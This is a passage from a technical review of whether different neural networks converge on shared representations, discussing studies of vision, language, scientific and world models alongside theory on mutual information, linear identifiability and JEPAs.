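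Matching distributions could not have worked on the artificial data with eight shared factors. Those factors occur equally often and with the same range of strengths, so renumbering them leaves both distributions unchanged, just as flipping the rectangle of four words did. Dhimoila and colleagues report that matching distributions worked as well as using pairs in another artificial test. The factors in that test seem just as interchangeable, so it is unclear why the method succeeded.

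### Dimensions that recur in 162 vision models

Comparisons between SAEs have so far covered only a few models at a time. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 by looking for concepts in each model's table of similarities. They used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and computed the similarity of photographs i and j as

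Sᵢⱼ = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the model's vectors for the two photographs and σ sets the scale. They then approximated the whole table S by W·Wᵀ, where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, a list of how strongly every photograph shows some property. The rows refer to the same photographs in every model, so one can compare columns between models without first aligning their spaces.

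For each pair of models, the Hungarian algorithm matched the 50 dimensions of one model to those of the other by squared cosine. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A score of 1 would mean that every model has the same dimension.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at about 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64 per cent of the highest score the method could have shown. Mahner and colleagues thus provide the same-model comparison needed to interpret a low match rate, and they find that models share some dimensions substantially but none completely.

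People could usually make sense of the widely shared dimensions. Crowd workers looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. In 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or idea, such as animals or food, sometimes combined with a similar appearance. Values on the most universal tenth of all dimensions differed mostly between kinds of object, while values on the least universal tenth differed mostly among photographs of the same kind.

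Part of this pattern may come from the method. A dimension that would not reappear in a second run on the same model also scores low, and that instability may also be why it looks meaningless. The results concern broad concepts, because the photographs show everyday objects and 50 dimensions are few compared with the thousands of entries in an SAE.

Universality did not increase with a model's accuracy on ImageNet (a correlation of −0.04 among 101 models) or with its number of parameters (0.08 among all 162). Huh and colleagues had found that vision models that solve more tasks resemble each other more. Both findings can be true because Huh and colleagues compared strong models with each other, while Mahner and colleagues compared each model with all the others, including weak ones. Architecture and training set size had no significant effect on universality. But among 23 networks of the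 same design, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on simpler image-processing tasks.

The shared dimensions also fit biological vision better. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that responds to objects, with a correlation of 0.74. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three photographs. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing.

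Shared dimensions are no more important to a model's similarities than unshared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the similarity table. The loss was unrelated to how widely models shared the removed dimension (correlation 0.01). Two vision models can therefore share a dimension for animals and still place different photographs close together, because dimensions that only one of them has affect the distances just as much.

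## Why models would converge, and how far theory says they must

The comparisons so far concern particular models, and other models might have given different results. A theory could establish what any two well-trained models must have in common, but two lines of theory seem to disagree about this. Huh and colleagues derive an idealised case in which models end up with identical similarities, as the strong form requires. Work on identifiability, which studies how much of a model's internals its training fixes, finds that models with identical predictions need to match only up to a linear map.

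### Three pressures towards agreement

Training searches a set of functions for one with a low average error, often with a penalty on complexity. Huh and colleagues argue that each part of this search reduces the number of representations a model can end up with.

Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. Predicting the next word already involves many tasks, since one passage may require adding numbers and another naming a capital city. Each extra training example adds a constraint. Their capacity hypothesis supposes that one representation is best. Two large networks can both reach it, even if their designs differ, whereas two small ones may be unable to express it and settle on different approximations. Finally, a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend towards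 simple fits even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows with size.

These arguments are plausible, but they leave open which kind of agreement results. Suppose a linear classifier can solve every task from the representation. In the earlier example of four words in two models, a classifier for "animal", for "French" or for any weighted mixture of the two works equally well on both models once its weights are adjusted. Adding more such tasks would never make the two models agree on distances. Greater capacity doesn't help either if several representations are equally good, because a larger network can reach any of them. A preference for simplicity could favor one of them, but which one would depend on what counts as simple under the training procedure.

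### A learner whose similarities are mutual information

Huh and colleagues make their argument precise for an idealised contrastive learner. In this setting, the world is a sequence of discrete events, and two events co-occur if they fall within a short window of time. The learner must distinguish pairs of observations that co-occur from pairs whose observations were picked independently. It scores each pair by the inner product of the two vectors that its encoder f assigns to the observations.

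The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair co-occurred. By Bayes' rule, these odds are proportional to how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

With enough data and a flexible enough encoder, the learner reaches

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

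The offset c cannot depend on a, because swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI. It is therefore the same for every pair.

Suppose an invented world contains apples, trees and lorries in equal numbers. The table below gives the counts for 900 co-occurring pairs. Chance would give 100 in every cell.

| | Apple | Tree | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 160 | 110 | 30 |
| Tree | 110 | 160 | 30 |
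| Lorry | 30 | 30 | 240 |

An apple and a tree occur together 1.1 times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is log 1.1, or 0.095. For an apple and a lorry, it is log 0.3, or −1.204. The PMI is 0.470 for two apples or two trees, and 0.875 for two lorries. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of each vector's inner product with itself, minus twice their inner product with each other, so the offset c cancels. The squared distance from apple to tree is 0.470 + 0.470 − 2 × 0.095, or 0.75. From apple to lorry it is 3.75, five times as much.

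The counts therefore fix every distance. If a camera and a writer each record every event one-to-one, the photographs and the words have the same table of counts, because replacing each photograph of an apple with the word "apple" changes no count. A model trained on the photographs and one trained on the words then learn the same distances. This is the strong form of the hypothesis, with the distances matching even in scale.

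The derivation requires discrete events, the same co-occurrence statistics in every modality, one encoder for both members of a pair, and a learner that reaches its optimum. Above all, it requires observations that lose no information about the events. If people write "apple" for both red and green apples, the co-occurrence table for words has one row where the table for photographs has two, so the two learners no longer have the same target.

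Bangachev and colleagues raise four further doubts about mutual information as an explanation for real models. Co-occurrence statistics may differ between training sets and modalities. The mutual information table would cover billions of items, while each representation has at most about 4,096 numbers. Inner products of such short vectors can reproduce so large a table only if it has a simple structure, and the researchers know of no evidence that it does. During training, contrastive models such as CLIP also adjust a temperature, a number that scales all the scores, and this changes the optimum. Finally, it isn't clear how the table relates to models trained in other ways, including language models.

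### Equal predictions leave a linear map open

A language model's last step uses an inner product too, but between two different kinds of vector. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and it stores an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) )

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Now replace every f(x) by A·f(x), where A is any invertible matrix, and every g(y) by (A⁻¹)ᵀ·g(y). The inner product becomes

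(A·f(x)) · ((A⁻¹)ᵀ·g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ·Aᵀ·(Aᵀ)⁻¹·g(y) = f(x)·g(y)

Every prediction stays the same, but the distances between the vectors f(x) change unless A is a rotation or reflection.

In the four-word example, doubling the first number and halving the second turns model A's vectors into model B's. A token with the output vector (1, ½) in A then needs (½, 1) in B to keep the same scores. With these vectors, "dog" scores 1 and "chien" scores 2 in both models. The two models could predict every next token identically, although the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "spoon" in one and "chien" in the other. So predictions alone could not guarantee the strong form, however accurate they were or however much text the models were trained on.

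The same formula also limits how much two models can differ. Suppose models with vectors f and f′ of the same length d make identical predictions for every text. Compare the probability of a token yⱼ with that of a reference token y₀. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

f(x)·(g(yⱼ) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(yⱼ) − g′(y₀))

Write this equation for d different tokens yⱼ and collect the differences of output vectors as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀ·f(x) = L′ᵀ·f′(x) for every text. If L′ is invertible,

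f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹·Lᵀ·f(x)

One linear map therefore relates the two models on all inputs. This is the one-linear-map claim set out earlier, which is stronger than separate readers and weaker than rotation with scaling. L′ must be invertible, which means that the output vectors must not all lie in a flat region with fewer than d dimensions. This requirement, known as the diversity condition, is mild for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

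Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the representations learned by a large family of models that predict labels or tokens are identifiable up to a linear map. The guarantee holds in the limit of infinite data and computation. In their experiments with finite models, representations moved closer to linear equivalence as model capacity and dataset size grew.

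This result helps explain why linear maps can transfer concepts between language models, but it applies only to the last layer of two models that assign probabilities to the same set of outputs. A vision model that matches altered views of a photograph and a language model that predicts tokens don't share a set of outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover comparisons between their representations of pictures and captions.

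Identifiability up to a linear map does not by itself mean that the vectors contain concepts that people would recognise. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect the two by assuming that hidden discrete concepts, such as the topic or the language, generate both the text so far and the next token. Under the diversity condition and some further ones, they show that

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

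The bracket lists the logarithm of the probability, given the text, of every possible combination of concepts cᵢ. If a text leaves a 90 per cent chance that the language is French and a 10 per cent chance that it is English, the two logarithms differ by log 9, about 2.2. The matrix A and offset b that turn these logarithms into the vector are the same for every text. Two models may have different matrices A, so this supports the claim that models share concepts, but not that their vectors are the same distances apart.

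The formula is exact if the text and its next token together reveal the whole combination of concepts. Otherwise, the chosen tokens must change the probabilities of the concepts very little, while their output vectors must differ enough to span the whole space. These requirements are in tension because Liu and colleagues build the matrix A from the same differences that have to be small. The formula also describes how concepts map to a vector, but the vector doesn't necessarily determine the concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and a vector of a few thousand numbers can't preserve an arbitrary list with one entry for each combination. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect linear probes to work, but doesn't guarantee that they will work for every concept.

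### Nearly equal predictions

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and two models can make nearly the same predictions while having very different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) analyses pairs of models whose output vectors depend on a scale ρ. As ρ grows, both models assign a probability approaching 1 to the same answer, and the measured difference between their predictions approaches zero.

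Two models can make nearly identical predictions even when no linear map relates their representations. For example, two models might each represent an input as a single number and answer a yes-or-no question, with the log-odds of "yes" equal to ρ times that number. Three inputs whose correct answer is "yes" have the representations 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 3 and 2 in the other. If ρ is 10, both models give "yes" a probability above 0.9999 for all three inputs, and a larger ρ brings the predictions even closer. But no linear map turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 2. If the predictions were exactly equal, the representations would have to be proportional.

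The problem arises because it is hard to tell from a confident answer how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. Predicting text probably constrains models more, since several next words are often plausible and their relative probabilities matter. Even so, two language models can have almost the same average error without being close to linearly equivalent.

### One encoder or two, and what training selects

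The derivation from mutual information and the result on linear maps are compatible because they concern different inner products. Huh and colleagues' learner uses one encoder for both members of a pair, so replacing f by A·f changes both vectors. The inner products then stay the same for all pairs only if A preserves distances between the inputs' vectors. A language model instead takes the inner product of f(x) with an output vector from a separate list, and changing the output vectors can cancel the effect of A. A contrastive model with separate encoders for images and text has the same freedom, unless another constraint, such as a fixed length for all vectors, removes it. The rescaling that Murphy and Brostow described inside language models also allows fewer maps than the formula alone suggests.

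Even when predictions don't determine the map, the training procedure may. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose one direction of the representation and the matching direction of the output vectors both have size 1. Multiplying the first by a and dividing the second by a doesn't change the predictions, but it changes the penalty to a² + 1/a². This is 2 when a is 1 and 4.25 when a is 2, so weight decay favours keeping the two sizes equal.

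Shi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a linear autoencoder. It compresses an input x to E·x and rebuilds it as W·E·x, where E and W are matrices. Any invertible matrix applied after E can be cancelled in W, so the best solutions form a large family. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference

C = E·Eᵀ − Wᵀ·W

never changes during training. Any imbalance between encoder and decoder at the random start therefore persists to the end. If the imbalance along some direction is λ, the final representation stretches squared lengths by the factor

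ω = (λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

relative to the balanced solution. An imbalance of 1.5 doubles them, and one of −1.5 halves them. Two runs with independent random starts almost surely have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) below 1, and more data doesn't remove the difference. Weight decay does remove it for runs on the same data, and so does forcing W to be the transpose of E. With or without these measures, such runs preserve the same subspace of the data and differ only by an invertible linear map. In this model, the data decide what the runs share, and the training procedure decides whether they also agree on distances.

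Shi and colleagues recorded their predictions before testing them. In linear autoencoders without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerances at any finite sample size. With weight decay, tied weights or a small starting scale, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 samples upwards.

They then trained networks with a linear head to classify small synthetic images from a generative model, with mixed results. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances, as predicted. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, although the group had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable. When they trained the head by gradient flow, the initial imbalance added 0.54 to 0.59 standard deviations to the disagreement on distances. But about three standard deviations of disagreement remained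 even when the head started out balanced, so the predicted agreement failed there too. The mechanism in the theorem exists in trained networks but explains only some of the differences between them.

### The same data under different objectives

The derivation from mutual information also depends on the learner's objective. Shi and colleagues compare InfoNCE, a standard contrastive objective that leads to the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, with a spectral contrastive objective that leads to the ratio itself. In the world of apples, trees and lorries, the spectral learner's squared distance from apple to tree is 1.6 + 1.6 − 2 × 1.1 = 1.0, and from apple to lorry it is 1.6 + 2.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 3.4. The lorry is still farther from the apple than the tree is, but the squared distance is 3.4 times as large, compared with five times for the InfoNCE learner.

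For an idealised finite world in which all vectors have length one, they prove that, with enough data, two such learners order all distances the same way, so one increasing curve relates the two sets of distances, while their CKA stays below 1. Simulations of that world matched the theorem, though getting the same order for the distances among just eight inputs took about 17 billion examples. The prediction failed in networks trained on 500,000 synthetic images. All 64 pairs of networks differed even in which inputs were neighbours, and in the median pair the best increasing curve removed only 15 per cent of the mismatch left by a straight line. The group had found the same kind of scatter between pretrained vision and language models, so allowing for a change of scale does not make the strong form hold in either case.

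Bangachev and colleagues discuss a more favourable proof about deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. It shows that stochastic gradient descent leads these networks to representations that match up to rotation and scaling. But it also implies that all the layers of one such network match one another in this way. Bangachev and colleagues consider the setting too simple to explain practical models, whose layers do different work.

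### Which pairs of inputs a model learns from

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun attribute convergence to the pairs of inputs that a model learns to treat as alike. The JEPAs in their proof must give paired inputs similar vectors. They must also keep the vectors' entries uncorrelated and equal in variance, which prevents the model from giving every input the same vector.

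The states of the world can be treated as points, with a link between two states for every training pair that joins them. If each state is assigned one number, the best assignment is the one that varies least along the links. For pairs that follow the table of apples, trees and lorries, this assignment separates lorries from the other two, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two members of a pair. The next best separates apples from trees, with a correlation of 0.17. This gap makes the one-number solution unique except for its sign. In general, a solution with k numbers per state is unique up to rotation if there is such a gap after the k-th. Models of different modalities whose pairs link the same states in the same way therefore reach the same solution, up to a rotation.

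That agreement still depends on the learners sharing an objective. A JEPA that represents this world with two numbers must give both numbers the same variance, which makes all three objects equally far apart. The other two learners instead put the lorry clearly farther from the apple than the tree is.

Xin Li's objection to uniqueness, in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, is that this gap disappears if both members of every pair show exactly the same state, because no link then joins different states. With 60 states, each represented by 8 numbers, the family of perfect solutions then has 436 dimensions, and rotations account for 28 of them. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem also allows pairs of different but related states, so it isn't vacuous in general. But their experiments don't establish that the gap exists, and captions violate another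 of the theorem's premises because they omit part of what a picture shows.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows that the best representation is sometimes unique up to rotation or reflection. LeJEPA requires its vectors to follow a standard normal distribution. If the world's hidden variables are also normal, and each has correlation ρ between successive moments, any best representation is a rotation or reflection of those variables. This is because a nonlinear function of a normal variable is less correlated over time than the variable itself. For instance, its centred square has correlation ρ², which is 0.81 when ρ is 0.9. Within the class of worlds that the paper considers, the uniqueness result holds only for normal variables. Two models of such a world would satisfy the strong form exactly, but few would claim that the variables describing real objects are normally distributed.

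Balestriero and LeCun also distinguish good from bad training pairs. In a good pair, such as two captions that different people wrote for one photograph, the items share little except the scene. Two excerpts from one caption also share its wording, and two crops of one photograph also share its lighting, which makes them bad pairs. A model trained on bad pairs may use part of its vector for wording or lighting, which no rotation can match to anything in the other modality. If a model's vector has eight numbers and two of them store such details, the squared error after the best rotation is at least 4, compared with 16 for unrelated models. Li accepts this bound but points out that it can only show misalignment. When neither model stores such details, the bound is zero, but the models may still be unrelated.

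On this account, next-token prediction trains on bad pairs, because the beginning of a document and its continuation share an author's style as well as a subject. To test this, Balestriero and LeCun trained text models on the texts that accompany web images. They then compared these models with the vision model DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia. A text JEPA trained on good pairs reached a neighbour overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, while next-token prediction on the same texts took 900 million samples to reach 0.111. After 900 million samples, a 109-million-parameter JEPA reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for the language model Qwen2.5-72B.

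The comparison on identical texts is good evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment independently of scale. The JEPA's higher alignment than the 72-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence, because that model was trained on text of all kinds and the JEPA on text about pictures. Pairing texts that describe the same image also uses information from images, even though the text model never processes one. At an alignment score of 0.184, more than eight in ten neighbours still differ.

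### Shared meaning above different surfaces

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers next-token prediction. It uses invented pairs of languages in which a sentence starts as a single symbol. Each symbol expands into two others by one of several rules, giving 16 tokens after four rounds. The two languages share the rules for the early rounds, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols for the later rounds, which stand for vocabulary and grammar. A sentence and its translation are identical through the early rounds.

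The best way to predict the next token in such a language is to work from the observed tokens up to the hidden symbols and then back down to the next token, updating probabilities at each step. Doshi and colleagues assign one step to each layer of an imaginary network and calculate how similar its layers are for translated sentences. They predict that similarity is low near the input, highest in the middle, where the network represents the shared symbols, and low again near the output. They also predict that it increases with the number of shared levels and the amount of training data. Transformers trained on these languages showed all of these patterns, even when a separate network learned each language.

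The calculation also implies that similarity stays imperfect. Even in its middle layers, a network must retain details of its own language to produce the next token. For this kind of task, the best possible predictors would therefore not satisfy the strong form over their whole vectors. The theory was built to explain neighbourhoods, and Doshi and colleagues measure how highly one representation ranks the other's nearest neighbours, not whether distances match.

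They predicted that subtracting the part of each layer that a linear map can predict from the previous layer would remove some of these retained details. In the language models Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the subtraction made the representations of English sentences more similar to those of their Romanian and Polish translations across most layers. Few of these theories have led to a successful prediction about real models, as this one did.

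In a single network that learned both languages, similar neighbourhoods did not guarantee that a probe for a shared symbol would work in both. A probe trained on one language failed on the other, however much data there was, unless the training data included sentences that mixed the two. Without such sentences, the network represented the concept in both languages but along different directions, so each language needed its own probe. The number of sentences needed for a probe to transfer was roughly inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

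### Shared attributes with different strengths

Bangachev and colleagues offer a statistical description of representations instead of a theory of training:

f(X) = A·(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of zeros and ones showing which attributes the input X has, and it is the same for every model. M lists the strength each model gives to each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the model's directions for the attributes. If these directions are nearly at right angles to each other, the similarity of two inputs is roughly the product of their strengths on each attribute they share, summed over those attributes.

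Inputs that share many attributes are therefore close in every model, provided that the strengths stay within certain limits and the noise is small. Exact distances still depend on the strengths. This would explain why models agree on neighbours more readily than on distances. Inputs that share only some of their attributes are not guaranteed to be close in every model. In the four-word example, "dog" shares one property with "spoon" and another with "chien", and which of the two is nearer depends on the strengths.

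To test the description, the group trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations and compared neighbours in the resulting codes. The codes usually agreed more than the original vectors, especially across modalities, and most exceptions were pairs of models from the same modality. The group also compared language models with text encoders on single words. Agreement was higher for common words, and the drop for rarer words followed one divided by the square root of word frequency, which is how errors shrink as more examples are averaged. A word four times as common would have half the noise. The pattern held among words that are a single token in every model and among words of one part of speech.

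More training data would then make models more alike simply by reducing their errors, at least until the differences in strength dominate. But the description assumes that every model has the same list of attributes, so it can explain why models that share concepts disagree on distances, though not why they came to share those concepts.

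## What models do not share, and whether reality explains what they do

Bangachev and colleagues assume that all models share one list of attributes, but real models may not. If a capable model lacks a concept altogether, the weak form fails for that concept, because no reader or map can recover it.

### Concepts that some models cannot contain

The clearest gaps in what models share come from their inputs. Chemists can write a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that lists its atoms and bonds, or as the coordinates of its atoms in space. One molecule can take several shapes, all with the same string. A model given only the string therefore produces the same vector for every shape, and no probe can recover from that vector whether the molecule is folded or stretched out. A model given the coordinates can preserve the difference.

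In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared string-based and coordinate-based models on small molecules and still found substantial agreement. They explain that each molecule in their collection is close to its most stable shape, so the string determines most of what the coordinates show. The models would presumably have agreed less on a collection with many shapes of each molecule.

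A concept can also be missing from a model's representation when the input contains it. Some architectures in the same comparison give a rotated structure the same vector as the original, so a probe can't recover the molecule's orientation from the vectors, even though the input coordinates specify it. This omission is deliberate and harmless, since a molecule's energy doesn't depend on its orientation, but it contradicts any version of the weak form that covers every property of the input.

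In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp give further examples of information that one modality has and another lacks. Tone of voice and facial expression can reveal sarcasm that a transcript does not show. Ordinary photographs record only light with wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres, the range that human eyes detect. Ramidi and Scharp also cite Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, who found that when each modality has information the other lacks, closer alignment can accompany worse performance. In such tasks, a model does better by preserving information the other modality cannot supply.

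The weak form can therefore cover only concepts that every model's input determines and that every model's training at least weakly favors preserving. This narrower claim is still testable, because one can look for a capable model that lacks such a concept.

### A shared part and a private part

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Chenming Shang and colleagues try to separate what models share from what is specific to each. They ran 25 vision transformers and 19 language models on captioned photographs. For each model, they kept the 500 directions in which its vectors vary most and rescaled them to vary equally, a step called whitening. They then fitted one rotation for each pair of models on 10,000 matched items and tested it on 10,000 others.

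Their main score compares displacements, the steps from one input to another:

cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' vectors for input i after whitening and rotation. The score is 1 if the vector from one photograph to another points in the same direction in both models. A second score, which they call pointwise, is the cosine between the two models' vectors for a single input after each model's average vector is added back. They computed both scores for single items and for concepts, where a concept's vector is the average of the vectors for members of a class such as "dog".

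| Pairs of models | Single items, pointwise | Single items, displacement | Concepts, pointwise | Concepts, displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and vision | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Language and language | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Vision and language | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Untrained networks scored near zero on displacements, so the agreement comes from training. Averages over a class agree better than single items do, presumably because averaging removes differences in pose, background and wording.

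Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs rather than the inputs' positions. The contrast is smaller than this suggests, because most of the gap between the columns comes from including each model's average in the position score. If we subtract those averages and pick two inputs independently, the expected inner product of the two models' displacements is twice that of their vectors for one input, and the expected squared lengths also double. The displacement score is therefore roughly the ordinary cosine for a single input, measured from each model's average.

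Whitening matters even more for the strong form. In the earlier example of four words in two models, whitening turns both models' rectangles into the same square. Every displacement then matches, although the original distances differ. So a score of 0.91 between language models is good evidence that one linear map relates them, but it doesn't show that a rotation alone would align them.

After whitening, the displacement score is roughly the average correlation over 500 matched pairs of directions. An average of 0.31 between vision and language could mean that some pairs are strongly correlated and many are barely correlated. When the researchers kept only the 20 largest directions, the score rose to 0.43.

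To find the directions on which models agree, they rotated all the models into one common space and averaged the covariances between every pair of models. They then ordered the directions of that space from most to least agreement. The directions with the most agreement form the shared part and those with the least form the private part, so the private part aligns poorly by construction. More informatively, linear probes identified ImageNet classes more accurately from the shared part than from a private part of the same size. Object classes, at least, are represented mostly in the directions on which models agree, as the weak form requires.

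Shang and colleagues interpret the private part as each model's special capabilities, such as the fine visual detail in DINO's vectors. They tested this by adding two small trainable modules to a frozen CLIP. One module feeds in DINO's vectors, and the other adjusts CLIP's text vectors to reproduce the similarities in a language model. With both modules, the smaller CLIP's accuracy at naming aircraft rose from 16.7 to 25.5 per cent, and its score on a test of visual detail rose from 19.3 to 26.0. With the DINO module alone, aircraft accuracy fell to 10.5 per cent and the visual detail score stayed at 19.3.

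DINO's vectors did not help until the text side changed too. CLIP names an aircraft by comparing the picture's vector with vectors for the possible names, so a failure may come from the picture's vector or from the name vectors. Only a probe on CLIP's picture vectors could show whether they lack the detail. The private part is a plausible place to look for missing concepts, but nobody has yet shown that a particular concept is present there and absent from the other models.

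The shared part also depends on what a model was most recently trained to do. Ten rounds of further training on ImageNet classification lowered the displacement score between CLIP's deep layers and their original versions from 1.0 to 0.72.

### Familiar and unfamiliar matter

Edamadaka and colleagues studied 59 scientific models, which take strings, atomic coordinates, protein sequences, protein structures or ordinary language as input. Researchers know fairly well which structures most of these models were trained on, so the models allow a comparison that is hard to make with web data. The main score is Huh and colleagues' hybrid of neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment.

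On small molecules, string models and coordinate models agreed more closely than any vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared. Large language models given the molecules as SMILES strings aligned strongly with the string models. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed almost twice as well as the best pairs for small molecules. On inorganic materials, models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model, even within single families.

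Agreement between models changes on inputs far from the training data. Edamadaka and colleagues took models trained mostly on materials and tested them on large molecules from another dataset. Errors in predicted energy rose. The models agreed less on close neighbours but more over the whole set of inputs. The researchers conclude that nearly all the models collapse onto a similar representation that contains little information. On familiar materials, by contrast, accurate models have similar representations, while weak models each have a different one.

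Similarity can therefore rise because every model loses the same distinctions. Their kernels then match better, but a probe for any of those distinctions fails on all of them. This makes a rising similarity score unreliable evidence that concepts are recoverable. It also means the weak form needs a stated range of inputs, since a concept may be recoverable from every model on familiar materials and from none on unfamiliar ones.

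Despite the collapse on other unfamiliar inputs, models with lower energy errors were again closer to the best model on a collection of small molecules, as measured across the whole set. An input's distance from the training data probably matters more than whether it lies inside or outside that data.

### Models that predict the next state

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, asked whether such models become alike when they learn the same environment through different vision encoders. Each model has a frozen encoder and a trainable predictor, which takes the encoder's vectors and the actions and predicts the next vectors. The predictors all have the same design. The encoders were four sizes of DINOv2; SigLIP, which is language-aligned; MAE, which learned by filling in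 masked parts of images; and ResNet18, an older convolutional network.

The researchers trained these models in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. They measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with a fixed reference predictor trained on the smallest DINOv2. The predictors trained on SigLIP and MAE grew more similar to the reference over ten rounds of training in most environments. The predictor trained on ResNet18 stayed near a low baseline.

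The predictors might have agreed only because their encoders were already similar. To check this, Li and colleagues measured agreement among the encoders, among the predictors after one round of training, and among the predictors after ten. Agreement usually fell from the encoders to the early predictors and then often rose again. In several environments it rose while the predictors became less like their own encoders, so the encoders' similarity doesn't explain the rise. Training on a common task evidently produced some of the agreement. Agreement did not keep rising steadily when training continued to about 50 rounds.

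ResNet18 is the exception. In the maze, its model succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts, slightly more than the models with the three larger versions of DINOv2, at 72 to 74 per cent, but it still had the lowest overlap with the reference. Similar success at the task therefore did not bring similar neighbourhoods. In two other environments, its model planned badly, reaching the goal in 26 and 30 per cent of attempts where the reference reached it in 90, so limited capability could explain its failure to converge there.

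This counts against a general strong form, but it is little evidence for or against the weak one. A model with unusual neighbourhoods may still encode where the agent and the walls are, and testing this would require probes for those concepts. Li and colleagues also joined layers from different predictors through small non-linear adapters, and several pairs of good models could still plan. This shows that a translator can put information from one model into a form another can use, though a non-linear adapter may compute some of that information itself.

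### The same picture from different insides

Two networks can even produce the same output for every input and compute it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it at every position produces the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's values in the same way shows what that neuron computes across the whole picture, and this can be done for every hidden neuron.

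One skull network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 variants at a time. Visitors had no set target and chose whatever looked interesting. The other network had the same layered design but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the bred network could alter the height of the mouth or make one eye wink, while in the trained network it distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

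Based on such cases, Kumar and colleagues propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They suggest that a network trained by gradient descent towards one fixed objective tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces (fracture) and to mix pieces that should be independent (entanglement). The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each concept once and keeps separate concepts apart.

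The trained network still looked fractured, and the bred one still varied sensibly, both when the researchers looked along the directions of greatest variance and when they changed the weights in random directions. Neither test depends on single neurons, so the results count against the objection that the trained network has tidy features which a rotation of its neuron axes would reveal. The researchers also point out that the trained network's fine, high-frequency patterns bear little resemblance to a skull.

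It is less clear whether a network trained on one picture resembles a model trained on much of the web. Huh and colleagues expect many tasks to push models towards economical solutions, and the skull network was trained on only one. Picbreeder's visitors also selected, over many generations, for networks whose variants looked interesting, which gradient descent never did. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This fits a fractured concept of addition, but it would also fit a single mechanism that animal names disrupt. The researchers concede that such errors fade in larger models but note that the underlying fracture could remain, which makes it difficult to test for fracture from behaviour.

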